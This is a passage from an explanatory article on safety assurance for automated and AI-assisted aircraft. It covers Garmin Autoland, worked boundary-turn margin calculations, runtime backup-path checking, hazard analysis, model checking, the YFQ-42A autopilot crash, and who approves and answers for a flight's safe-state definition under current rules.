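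The wording reflects a difference in reliability. Airliners' automatic landing systems have two or three copies of important equipment, and the usual target for such aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this standard would have kept Autoland out of most small aircraft. Garmin argued for a lower standard because an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly it would probably crash without Autoland, and the regulators broadly agreed. Straub did not disclose which requirements they relaxed.

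Whether Autoland makes a landing safer depends on whether the crew can still fly. Suppose, for illustration, that it fails to land safely once in 1,000 attempts. If the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash, Autoland prevents nearly every death. If a healthy crew would fail only once in 100,000 attempts, using Autoland makes an unsafe landing 100 times more likely. But the King Air's crew faced icing, cloud, mountains and an unexplained fault, which all raise a crew's own failure rate by an unknown amount. Two alert pilots watching Autoland might well do better than the pilots or Autoland alone.

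That last argument works only if the pilots know when to step in. According to The Air Current, the manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway when the King Air was one kilometre away, at perhaps 55 m/s, the pilots would have had about 18 seconds to see it, realise that Autoland would keep landing, cancel it and climb. The time condition applies to pilots in the cockpit as well as remote pilots.

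The decision to leave Autoland on looks easiest to defend in the first minutes, when the pilots were wearing masks and did not know what had failed. It is harder to defend near the airport, when one button press would have let them tell the tower that they were well. Some of AvBrief's readers angrily made this point, comparing the broadcast to a false emergency call. Another reader replied that withdrawing an emergency halfway through could have caused more confusion, especially if the fault had then got worse. None of these readers were there, but the second argument is somewhat persuasive because controllers had already cleared the airspace.

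The pilots' accountability is also in dispute. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party is authorised to act and another answers for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor. Autoland controlled the flight path and most of the radio, and its screens were designed for passengers. It seems fair to hold the crew to account for choosing to leave it on, but less fair to blame them for a failure that neither the manual nor the display would have helped them foresee.

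Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, treats this as a design question, asking what information and capability a person must have before anyone can hold them accountable for an aircraft. His company intends to keep a trained pilot in command, first on board and later on the ground. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, explains the appeal of the opposite approach, in which automation handles every task of a function. This removes misunderstandings between pilot and machine, and engine controls already work this way. Garmin did much the same by designing for an absent pilot, but the King Air's pilots were present, so the misunderstandings returned.

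### Who should be the last resort?

Some people want a human as the last resort because designers cannot foresee everything. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 report by an FAA working group on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A stored response is also a procedure, so it could easily have failed to cover the same malfunctions. But the figures include only incidents in which pilots succeeded, so they don't measure how often pilots in similar trouble failed or made things worse.

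Others want automation as the last resort because the human may be absent or respond too late. The Learjet crash is the clearest evidence for this. Neogi and colleagues add the example of an eight-rotor passenger aircraft whose control system has a catastrophic fault, where it is unclear what a pilot could do, however quickly they reacted. Human factors specialists also accept that crews do not always respond to failures as designers expect. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to address this in their safety guidance.

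Autoland's record in service gives little support to the second camp. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in real service, on the King Air. Two conscious pilots were aboard, so Autoland has yet to save an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated. Garmin's extensive flight tests are better evidence that the system can land an aircraft, but they could not cover everything that might happen in a real emergency.

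Much of the disagreement comes from using "last resort" in two senses. It can mean the party that may overrule everyone else, and the evidence on unforeseen malfunctions favours giving that power to a pilot who is alert and has time. It can also mean the party that acts when nobody else does, which has to be the aircraft because an absent pilot cannot act. Autoland provides for both, since it acts without a pilot and a pilot can cancel it.

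It lacks a way for a pilot to answer "I am here, carry on". The cargo aircraft's ground station should offer that as a third choice, alongside accepting control and not responding. The automatic response would continue, and controllers would hear that a pilot was supervising it. The pilot could still take over later, but the aircraft should make a new offer with current figures when the time condition holds again. Otherwise, a pilot who accepted control halfway through the turn away from the town, using an explanation written 30 seconds earlier, might roll the aircraft out of the turn and back towards the boundary.

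## Checking the definition against the operating boundary

The cargo aircraft's triggers, responses, monitor and rules for handing over control all rest on estimates of wind, fuel, delay and position. Before anybody signs the definition, the planners should check that the response in each row of its table stays within the limits and reaches its endpoint before energy or time runs out. This must hold from every permitted state in which the trigger can fire, with the response's delays and errors included.

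### The claim in symbols

Engineers can write the claim precisely enough for a program to test it:

for every x₀ in P and every w in W, some T ≤ T_max exists such that

x(t) ∈ S for all t from 0 to T, and x(T) ∈ B

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the aircraft's state, which includes its position, height, speed, heading, fuel and phase of flight. The state when the trigger fires is x₀, and x(t) is the state t seconds later.
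- P contains every permitted state in which the trigger can fire.
- w is one combination of wind, delays and sensor errors, and W contains every combination that the definition allows for.
- S is the safe set, which contains the states that respect every limit. Fuel is part of the state, so dropping below the reserve counts as leaving S, just as crossing an airspace boundary does.
- B is the backup set, a part of S in which the fallback controller can keep the aircraft.
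- T is the time at which the aircraft enters B, and T_max is the latest time allowed.

The backup set has a condition of its own. If π is the fallback controller, a rule that turns each state into a command u, then:

if x(T) ∈ B, the commands u = π(x) keep x(t) in B until the endpoint or the next response

The safe set S alone is not enough, because an aircraft can be within every limit and still be about to break one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wingman at exactly the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The wingman is still in S, but no available command will keep it there.

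Because fuel runs out, the controller only has to keep the aircraft in the backup set B until something else takes over. For the hold at 28 km, B is the circle flown with at least 22 kg of fuel on board. When fuel falls to 22 kg, the aircraft must start its return, so every state in which the hold can end must be in P for the return. Planners who check each response separately could approve a hold that ends in a state from which the return no longer works.

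Because the claim includes the words "for every", a response that works only in average wind, or from only 99 of 100 starting positions, does not satisfy it.

### How far from the boundary the aircraft must turn

Suppose the cargo aircraft flies straight at the edge of its permitted airspace at 50 m/s. It takes 5 seconds to detect the problem, decide and start to turn, and then turns at 30 degrees of bank. The radius of the turn is:

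50² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 441 m

In still air, the aircraft flies 250 metres during the reaction time. A quarter-turn then brings it parallel to the boundary and carries it one radius closer:

50 × 5 + 441 = 691 m

A 15 m/s tailwind raises the ground speed to 65 m/s, so the reaction time uses 325 metres. The turn also has to go beyond 90 degrees. When the nose points along the boundary, the wind is still pushing the aircraft across it at 15 m/s. The aircraft stops getting closer only when its own motion away from the boundary cancels the wind:

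50 × cos θ = −15, so θ ≈ 107.5° or 1.876 radians

Turning that far takes 441 × 1.876 ÷ 50, or about 16.6 seconds. The turn itself carries the aircraft 441 × sin 107.5°, or 421 metres, towards the boundary, and the wind adds another 248 metres:

325 + 421 + 248 = 994 m

Stopping the calculation at 90 degrees would give 974 metres, which is 20 metres too little. Navigation error has to be added to either total.

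Now suppose the planners had set the trigger 800 metres from the boundary.

| Tailwind | Distance needed | Result with an 800 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 691 m | 109 m to spare |
| 5.6 m/s | 800 m | Just reaches the boundary |
| 10 m/s | 889 m | Crosses by 89 m |
| 15 m/s | 994 m | Crosses by 194 m |

In the strongest wind, the aircraft crosses the boundary about 13 seconds after the trigger and stays outside for about 18 seconds, even if it keeps turning. If the town lies there, the response takes the aircraft over the people it was meant to avoid.

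The definition permits winds of up to 10 m/s, so an 800-metre margin fails the check even in permitted winds. The planners could move the trigger outwards or allow a steeper turn. At 45 degrees of bank, the aircraft needs only 711 metres in the 15 m/s tailwind, but its stall speed rises from 30 to about 36 m/s.

The 1.3 km threshold for a 20-degree turn passes the check in a 10 m/s wind because the planners calculated it for that wind. In a 15 m/s wind, the same turn and its four seconds of delay need 1.32 km, even before adding an allowance for position error. The planners therefore also need a trigger for wind that exceeds the forecast.

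### Checking the backup during the flight

Gatekeeper, a method from a laboratory at the University of Michigan, applies the same reasoning in flight. It lets a vehicle follow a new plan only if it can leave that plan safely. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends the method from one vehicle to several.

The software takes a nominal path from a planner or controller that nobody has to trust. It then builds a candidate path that follows the nominal path until a switch time t_s and a backup path after that. The candidate is valid if it stays in the safe set, reaches the backup set within a fixed time and remains there. With several vehicles, the candidate must also keep a minimum distance from the paths the others have committed to.

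The software tries many switch times and commits to the valid candidate that switches latest, so the vehicle can stay on the nominal path as long as possible. If no candidate is valid, the vehicle continues along the path it committed to earlier.

On the cargo aircraft, the AI function would supply the nominal path and the autopilot would fly the committed one. Suppose a proposed shortcut points straight at the boundary from 3 km away. In a 10 m/s tailwind, the 30-degree turn needs 589 metres, so the latest valid switch time is:

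(3,000 − 589) ÷ 60 ≈ 40 seconds

Allowing for position error and a safety margin would make the switch another couple of seconds earlier. The aircraft commits to flying the shortcut until the switch and then turning away. A second later, the software checks again. If the AI function has by then proposed a bend that keeps clear of the boundary, the aircraft can commit to that instead. If it has crashed, the aircraft turns away as planned.

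This calculation leaves out the 5-second reaction time because the timing of the aircraft's turn is already set. That holds only while the aircraft follows the committed path. If a gust or a fault pushes it off that path, a monitor has to detect the deviation, and the calculation must include the reaction time again.

The proof of safety works by induction. The vehicle starts with a valid path, and each update either replaces it with another valid path or leaves it in place, so the vehicle always has one. The proof does not apply without a valid path at the start, so the cargo aircraft's software must find a valid backup before take-off.

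Vielmetti and colleagues use the method to keep aircraft in formation. A leader flies a path that a planner has already checked, and the followers use that path as their shared backup. A follower that cannot safely hold its place joins the leader's path, with enough space between it and the others.

They simulated one leader and two followers in 100 random environments. Each was a cube with 100-metre sides and 25 cylindrical obstacles.

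| Method | Runs without a collision | Mean formation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 6.32 |
| Predictive controller | 68% | 4.32 |
| Control barrier filter | 22% | 7.48 |

The predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises the path ahead, kept a tidier formation because it left its place less often. The lower collision rate matters more in an approved response. The comparison is reasonably fair to the other two methods, which could adjust their speed and replan 60 times a second. However, when those methods found no solution that met every constraint, the researchers let them treat the spacing between aircraft as a strong preference instead of a hard limit.

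After a hundred successes, the failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but only for the aircraft in the model. In the model, obstacles are known and stationary, there is no wind, the aircraft receives the others' paths instantly, and its calculations take no significant time. Vielmetti and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and plan to study delayed and incomplete communication. The leader's path also ends, and the guarantee lasts beyond that point only if the aircraft can land there or start another response.

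### Hazard analysis

The formal claim covers only the triggers and errors that people include in it, and hazard analysis helps people find them. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw every controller, human or automatic, and the signals between them. They then ask how each command could cause harm if a controller gave it in the wrong situation, failed to give it, mistimed it, or applied it for too long or too briefly.

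Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to plan a flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A separate system would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside its airspace. They listed five kinds of accident, six hazards and 14 common scenarios that could lead to those hazards. A lost GPS signal, for example, could contribute to a loss of separation, an airspace violation and a failure to carry out the mission.

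The analysis also changed the design by showing that the controllers needed extra signals and the crew needed a check before switching on the network. Without that check, somebody could start a test too close to the boundary or the other aircraft for the safety system to have room to act. For example, an aircraft with a correctly calculated 994-metre trigger would still cross the boundary if somebody activated the system 600 metres from it.

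STPA does not estimate how often any of this happens, and it depends on the analysts' ability to imagine what could go wrong. Hobbs and colleagues also expected the pilots or ground crew to notice anything outside the foreseen conditions, and a safety pilot on board could take over. Nobody can take over the cargo aircraft in the radio gap, so its planners can use the method but cannot make the same assumption.

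### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state that an aircraft could reach from a given start. Engineers can also run it backwards to find every state from which a response still works. For the boundary turn in still air, the backward result fits into one line:

distance needed = 250 × cos φ + 441 × (1 − sin φ)

Here φ is the angle between the aircraft's track and the shortest line to the boundary. A head-on approach needs 691 metres, an approach at 45 degrees needs 306 metres, and an aircraft flying parallel to the boundary needs none. A trigger based on this map would cause fewer needless turns than one based on a fixed distance.

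In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) applied similar reasoning to the automatic landing of an imaginary electric aircraft that takes off vertically. They defined three types of nested safety region and mapped the speeds from which the aircraft could stop within two seconds. They also had to account for the vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift. They approximated the boundary of this state with an ellipsoid, which simplifies the calculation, but the ellipsoid must enclose the whole danger region or some dangerous states will be mapped as safe.

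Reachability analysis comes closest to checking the words "for every", because it covers whole sets of states and not just samples. But the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. Six variables with 100 values each already make a trillion combinations. Engineers therefore use a simplified model of the aircraft, and the result is only as reliable as that model.

### Model checking the phase table

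The definition's table of phases and triggers has few enough states for a program to examine them all. The planners listed nine failures, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 2⁹ or 512 combinations. Six phases, three fuel bands and ten possibilities for the active response raise the total to:

512 × 6 × 3 × 10 = 92,160 states

That is far too many to check in a meeting, but a model checker can do it easily. The planners would use it to check whether every airborne state has a response, whether any two rows require conflicting responses, and whether every chain of responses ends with the aircraft on the ground or under a pilot's control.

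The cargo aircraft's table would fail these tests. It covers an alarm below decision speed on the take-off roll, but not above it. It has no row for a lost link during the climb or the approach, and none for an engine failure on the approach. It covers traffic on a collision course only in the radio gap. Two rows also conflict if the link has failed after the gap and fuel is low, because one requires the aircraft to fly to its destination and the other to the nearest open airfield, which may be the alternate. The planners have to add the missing rows and rank the conflicting ones before the definition is fit to approve.

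Usach and colleagues checked their policy with the model checker NuSMV, but the check missed needless flight terminations because no listed property forbade them. The planners should therefore choose carefully which properties to check. A model checker also treats "glide to a listed site" as a single step regardless of whether the site is 5 km or 15 km away, so somebody has to calculate the distance separately.

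An assurance case can combine the two kinds of evidence in a structured argument that links each safety claim to its support. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, propose using one to organise results from model checking and simulation. For the cargo mission, model checking could support the claim that every failure has a response, and simulation could support the claim that the aircraft can fly that response.

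### Simulation with injected faults

In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately break something in a simulated mission and watch what the safety system does. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports such tests for road vehicles. The injected faults made a planner skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste so much of its budget that it could no longer finish the trip. Each of the six set-ups was tested in 108 runs.

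With no protection, the simulated car completed 44 per cent of its missions. Monitors that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected no mission faults. A monitor that checked the mission's current state detected faults at a rate of 41 per cent, but the success rate stayed at 44 per cent because it often reacted too late. The best monitor, which predicted where each command would lead, raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the rate of restricted-zone violations from 0.31 to 0.15.

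For aircraft planners, the most instructive result is that one monitor detected faults without improving success. Counting detected faults would have made it look useful, so a test of a safe-state definition should count how often the aircraft reaches an acceptable endpoint, not how often an alarm sounds. Even the best monitor's result would be poor for an aircraft near a town, and these results came from cars, which can slow down while the system deals with a problem.

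The planners of the cargo flight could simulate each of the nine failures every 500 metres along the route, in five different winds. That makes 8,100 half-hour flights, which would take about 40 hours to run at 100 times real speed. They should add more runs around the edges of the radio gap and just above and below each fuel limit, where a small change leads to a different response.

### Hardware and flight tests

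A simulation uses the delays its programmers gave it. Connecting the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft shows how long the computer takes to respond, including when it is busy. Each extra second of delay reduces the margin at the boundary by 50 metres in still air and 65 metres in the 15 m/s tailwind. A flight test adds the real wind, sensors and control surfaces, so it can also show whether the aircraft takes longer to roll into its turn than the model predicted.

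After their simulations, Vielmetti and colleagues flew three small quadcopters through a narrow gate. The followers left formation, passed through in single file and formed up again, and all five runs succeeded. But a computer had calculated the paths beforehand, and an indoor camera system supplied the quadcopters' positions. The runs therefore show that real quadcopters can fly such paths, but the software's ability to choose paths in flight has not been tested on hardware.

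Hobbs and colleagues planned a more gradual approach for their neural network. The leader would first be a computer simulation or a person in a ground simulator, so an error could not cause a real collision. Some tests would replace the network with a scripted controller that deliberately flies towards a limit. This tests the safety system much better than waiting for the network to make mistakes, because a well-trained network might make none during the test.

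### The automatic check before take-off

All this work uses ranges of wind, mass and fuel, but on the day of the mission the aircraft has one forecast, one load and one list of open sites. A small program can recalculate every row of the definition with those values and prevent take-off if any row fails.

The 800-metre trigger passes the check on a calm morning. In the afternoon, the forecast shows an 8 m/s wind towards the town, and the turn needs 848 metres. The program should reject the flight and show which row failed, so that the planners know what to change. Slowing to 45 m/s near the boundary would reduce the distance to 728 metres, but the planners would have to check that the lower speed still suits every response that might follow.

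The program is useful because it takes seconds and never skips a row, as a tired person might at the end of a long shift. It cannot verify the forecast. It should also check a range around each value, so that a flight that passes at 5.6 m/s does not fail a minute later at 5.7 m/s.

### Authority, airspace and failed components

A response can keep well clear of the ground and every boundary and still be unacceptable. The planners need to ask three more questions about each one:

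- Does the AI function have any power during the response that it did not have before?
- Does the whole path, with its errors, lie in airspace that the flight has permission to use?
- Does the response need anything that the trigger has just taken away?

The next table applies these questions to responses that look sensible at first.

| Problem on the cargo flight | Unacceptable response | Reason | Acceptable response |
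|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic ahead in the radio gap | The AI function picks a way round | It has no authority to change the route there | The autopilot flies a fixed avoiding turn |
| Storm on the route | Fly round it through the next sector | Nobody has cleared that airspace | Hold or return |
| Satellite position lost | Return and land automatically | The landing needs that position | Continue on motion sensors, then descend over listed empty ground |
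| Engine stops | Glide with the autopilot on generator power | The generator stops with the engine | The same glide on a battery that lasts well over three minutes |

The AI function can gain authority over the flight in less obvious ways. If the monitor terminates the flight whenever the function reports very low confidence, a single incorrect confidence value can end the flight, even though the function cannot move a control surface. The reported confidence should therefore do no more than disconnect the function.

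Hobbs and colleagues drew their control diagram roughly in order of authority, with each controller above the things it commands. This makes it easy to see where two controllers at the same level can send conflicting commands, so that the design needs a rule for which one takes priority. In their flight test, the ground station, the leader and the wingman could all stop the test, but the wingman's safety pilot had the final say on safety.

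The airspace question applies to the whole area the aircraft may fly through during the response. A half-turn at 30 degrees of bank is nearly 900 metres wide in still air, so an aircraft that turns back from one boundary may cross another if its corridor is narrow. Descending can also take an aircraft into airspace that belongs to someone else. Regulators set containment requirements for such areas, but planners need to know the geometry of the response regardless.

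For the third question, the planners can list what each response needs and what each trigger removes, and a program can look for anything on both lists. This check can miss conflicts if the lists are incomplete. People remember to include the radio and the satellite receiver, but easily forget a shared power supply, a clock or a number in a settings file.

### The YFQ-42A and the wrong weight

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, the Air Force took part in the review,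 and flights resumed by 21 May.

The fault was in the autopilot, not the AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying and takes instructions from separate mission software, which the magazine calls the "AI pilot". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this aircraft. Run-time assurance often treats the autopilot as the trusted component, as the cargo aircraft does, but the crash shows that conventional software also needs to be tested before it is trusted.

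The company has not described the error in detail, so the public cannot tell whether the autopilot received wrong figures or mishandled correct ones. The company also has not said that a fallback failed. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued on the day of the incident, a spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" and, in the same sentence, that there were no injuries. The safeguards he mentioned could be the choice of a remote test site as easily as anything on board.

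However, the crash suggests how one wrong number could defeat a whole safety system. Aircraft software uses weight to calculate stall speed and the lift needed for a turn, and the centre of gravity to estimate how strongly the nose will respond to the controls. If the main controller, the monitor and the fallback all read both values from the same file, an error there affects all three.

At its planned weight and 35 m/s, for example, the cargo aircraft can bank to about 43 degrees before it stalls, so a 30-degree fallback turn looks safe. If the aircraft is 20 per cent heavier than the weight on file, its stall speed is about 33 m/s and it stalls at only 28 degrees of bank. The monitor calculated its limit from the wrong weight, so it registers the turn as well inside that limit. Switching from the AI function to the fallback does not help, since the fallback flies the turn that causes the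 stall.

Units can cause the same trouble. Hobbs and colleagues give the turn-radius formula for speeds in knots and distances in feet:

radius = speed² ÷ (11.26 × tangent of the bank angle)

Used correctly, the formula for knots and feet gives almost the same radius as the metric formula. If somebody enters 50 metres per second as 50 knots, the result is 385 feet. Misread as 385 metres, that is close enough to the true 441 metres to look believable, and every program that copies the formula will then turn the aircraft too late by the same amount.

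Two teams who write the fallback and monitor programs separately would not catch either error if they work from the same document. The planners need a second source for the value. They can weigh the aircraft after loading and calculate the centre of gravity from the load on each wheel. The take-off roll is another check, because an aircraft that is 20 per cent too heavy accelerates about 17 per cent more slowly with the same thrust. If it has not reached a set speed in the expected time, it can still brake on the runway. This check cannot distinguish excess weight from a weak engine or a dragging brake, but all three are good reasons to stop.

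### What the checks cannot rule out

Even a complete proof covers only the failures that engineers listed. If nobody thought of a loose parcel that shifts the centre of gravity mid-flight, the model checker will not check for it and the simulator will not inject it. Incident reports and test pilots are a better source of unlisted failures than more simulated runs. A flight test revealed the YFQ-42A's fault, but one aircraft was lost.

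Models of the surroundings are another source of error. Alves and colleagues, drawing on other researchers, separate risk, roughly the expected harm, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Wind illustrates both. The boundary calculation assumes steady wind, but a hill can double its strength on one side, and a forecast for the airfield may be a poor guide to conditions 600 metres up. Measurements taken during the flight cover only the air the aircraft has already flown through.

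People on the ground are harder still to predict. Suppose an aircraft coming down without control endangers an area of 200 square metres. If the population map shows ten people per square kilometre, the expected number of people in that area is:

0.0002 × 10 = 0.002

If a village fair has raised the density to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the expected number is one. The flight path, wind and software are the same in both cases, but the risk is 500 times as high. A census map would not show the fair, because it mostly records where people live.

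Rare combinations of failures are hard to assess because multiplying the individual failure rates can give a very wrong answer. If two components each fail once in 10,000 flights, independently, both fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. But if a lightning strike disables both once in 100,000 flights, they fail together about a thousand times more often. Testing each component separately can't show that their failures are independent.

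Flying more hours cannot close the gap either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a combination occurs less than once in 100,000 flights, an operator needs about 300,000 flights without seeing it. At ten flights a day, that would take about 82 years, and the software would change many times in that period. Hobbs and colleagues say that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They cite a study of how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive, so the figure is only a loose guide for aircraft.

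## Who approves the definition and who answers for it

A program can recalculate every row of the cargo aircraft's definition before take-off, but people have to accept the evidence and answer for the flight. First a regulator approves the aircraft and its fallback functions, then an authority permits the operator to carry out a type of operation, and finally a named person releases each mission. Air traffic controllers need to know what the aircraft will do when something fails, but they do not sign the definition.

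### The approval chain

The manufacturer has to show the regulator that the autopilot, the monitor and the flight termination system work as described. For an AI function, the regulator also needs evidence about its training. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an early US case in which Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose an advisory function at level D, where an error would do little harm. It gave the FAA details of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

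EASA also handles early applications project by project. An approval therefore gives the next applicant a precedent but no general rule, and it covers only one configuration. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that if a manufacturer moves an approved model to a different computer, EASA expects an analysis of which evidence still applies.

The operator then applies for approval to carry out a type of operation. For medium-risk drone flights in Europe, the national aviation authority reviews the operator's risk assessment, training and contingency procedures. It does not normally repeat this review for each flight.

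Under US airline rules, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning a flight and releasing it. The release lists details including the alternate airports and the minimum fuel. The dispatcher then monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if it can no longer continue safely as planned. A safe-state definition adds the approved responses to such a release, and the cargo operator could likewise require signatures from both the remote pilot in command and a dispatcher.

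Controllers need to know the lost-link route, the location and altitude of each hold, and how long the aircraft will wait before changing course. An FAA advisory committee has recommended standard lost-link procedures and changes to controllers' computer systems. Standard procedures help a controller who handles aircraft from ten operators, but they give each operator less freedom to write its own.

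| Part of the definition | Who settles it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller, monitor, termination logic | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | When the regulator accepts a new design |
| Triggers and order of responses | Manufacturer and operator, within the operating permission | When the operator revises its procedures |
| Route, holds, lost-link procedure, width of the safety buffers | Operator, with the authority and air traffic control | When the route or airspace changes |
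| Fuel, mass, wind limits for the day, open landing sites | The people who release the flight | Every mission |
| Choice among the approved responses | Aircraft or remote pilot | During the flight |

Most of a mission's definition therefore comes from earlier approvals. The people who release the cargo flight mainly enter values and confirm that sites are open, and do not decide whether an engine failure should lead to a glide.

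The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) makes the manufacturer responsible for systems that perform their intended function, but notes that this responsibility can pass to whoever modifies them. An operator who rewrites a trigger to suit one flight may therefore take on part of the manufacturer's job without the manufacturer's test data.

### Containment under the drone risk assessment

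European authorities assess medium-risk drone operations with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Its current version, 2.5, came out in 2024 from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. SORA divides the space around a flight into three parts:

- **Flight geography:** the airspace where the aircraft flies when everything is normal.
- **Contingency volume:** the airspace around it, where the aircraft carries out a contingency procedure such as turning back. Together with the flight geography, it makes up the operational volume.
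- **Ground-risk buffer:** the ground beyond the operational volume where the aircraft may come down after it leaves that volume.

If the aircraft leaves the operational volume, the operator has lost control of the operation, and an emergency procedure such as flight termination applies.

Near the town, the cargo aircraft's monitor starts a turn 1.3 km before the edge of the permitted airspace, so the contingency volume has to be at least 1.3 km wide there. Planners can start with the rule of thumb that the buffer should be as wide as the aircraft's flying height, which gives 600 metres.

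That buffer is too narrow if flight termination only cuts the engine, because the aircraft can glide 7.2 km from that height. If the aircraft carries a parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s, it takes two minutes to come down, and the strongest permitted wind carries it 1.2 km. The planners then need a buffer of at least 1.2 km, plus the distance the aircraft covers before the parachute opens.

If the planners use the same widths along the whole route, the contingency volume and buffer extend 2.5 km on each side. Over 90 km, they have to consider the population of 450 square kilometres of ground. The last row of the definition, which ends the flight "inside the cleared buffer", is acceptable only if they have considered that population.

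SORA requires stronger evidence of containment when many people live nearby. At the stricter levels, the operator must show that no single failure can take the aircraft beyond the buffer. A wrong weight that causes errors in the autopilot, the monitor and the fallback at once would violate this requirement, even though no component has broken.

Under SORA, the operator chooses whether an aircraft that loses its link will continue, return or land. That flexibility suits the cargo route with its radio gap, but it also means that a controller cannot use SORA to predict what an unfamiliar aircraft will do after losing its link.

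### Flights across borders

If the cargo route crossed a border, the standards of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, would also apply. The operator would need permission from each country on the route and would have to describe in its request the procedures for a lost command link and for lost contact with air traffic control. Fuller ICAO standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft are due to apply from 26 November 2026.

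These standards assume that a remote pilot is in charge of the flight. They fit the cargo aircraft reasonably well, since a pilot accepts its route before it enters the gap, but they fit much less well when an aircraft revises its own mission with nobody in contact.

### The US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight

In the United States, operators have needed case-by-case exemptions to fly drones routinely beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes Part 108, which would replace these exemptions with general requirements. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, and the White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July.

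The final rule may not differ much from the proposal. In July, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming" (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). He said the rule was delayed partly because the department did not want to tie it to particular technologies.

The proposal covers flights up to 400 feet (122 metres), so it would not apply to the cargo aircraft at 600 metres. It is still relevant because it assigns responsibility without a conventional remote pilot. The manufacturer would declare that the aircraft meets accepted standards. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), each operating company would name an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and adequate training. Flight coordinators would watch individual flights.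 In some circumstances, one supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones, though experts quoted in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* find the proposal inconsistent on this point.

DroneUp objects to dropping the remote pilot because it considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that lacks the training and standing of established safety roles. A suggested comment in *Part 108*, by the drone training business Drone U, would let the FAA authorise organisations instead of certifying individual pilots, but would keep a manual override for when conditions get worse. A pilot's licence usually settles both who answers for the flight and who can change it, but these positions separate the two questions. A supervisor can answer for fifty drones, but their ability to intervene usefully in one of them depends on time, workload and the radio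 link, as with any other handback.

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some airspace. Planners should not rely on this when they choose a response, because a pilot may not see a small drone in time to give way. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

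### What EASA proposes

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. EASA intends the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, in which a human decides or can override the system. A second proposal was to follow in 2026. EASA's terms of reference for this work list rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone traffic services and aerodromes for amendment, so the work could affect almost everyone in the approval chain.

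Level 3 appears in Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, which came out on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. EASA describes Level 3 operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present". Humans can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B system, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

The concept paper also introduces two forms of oversight for Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a human. The post is a second-hand summary of a draft, so a designer should not treat its wording as a requirement, but both ideas clearly affect how a safe state is defined.

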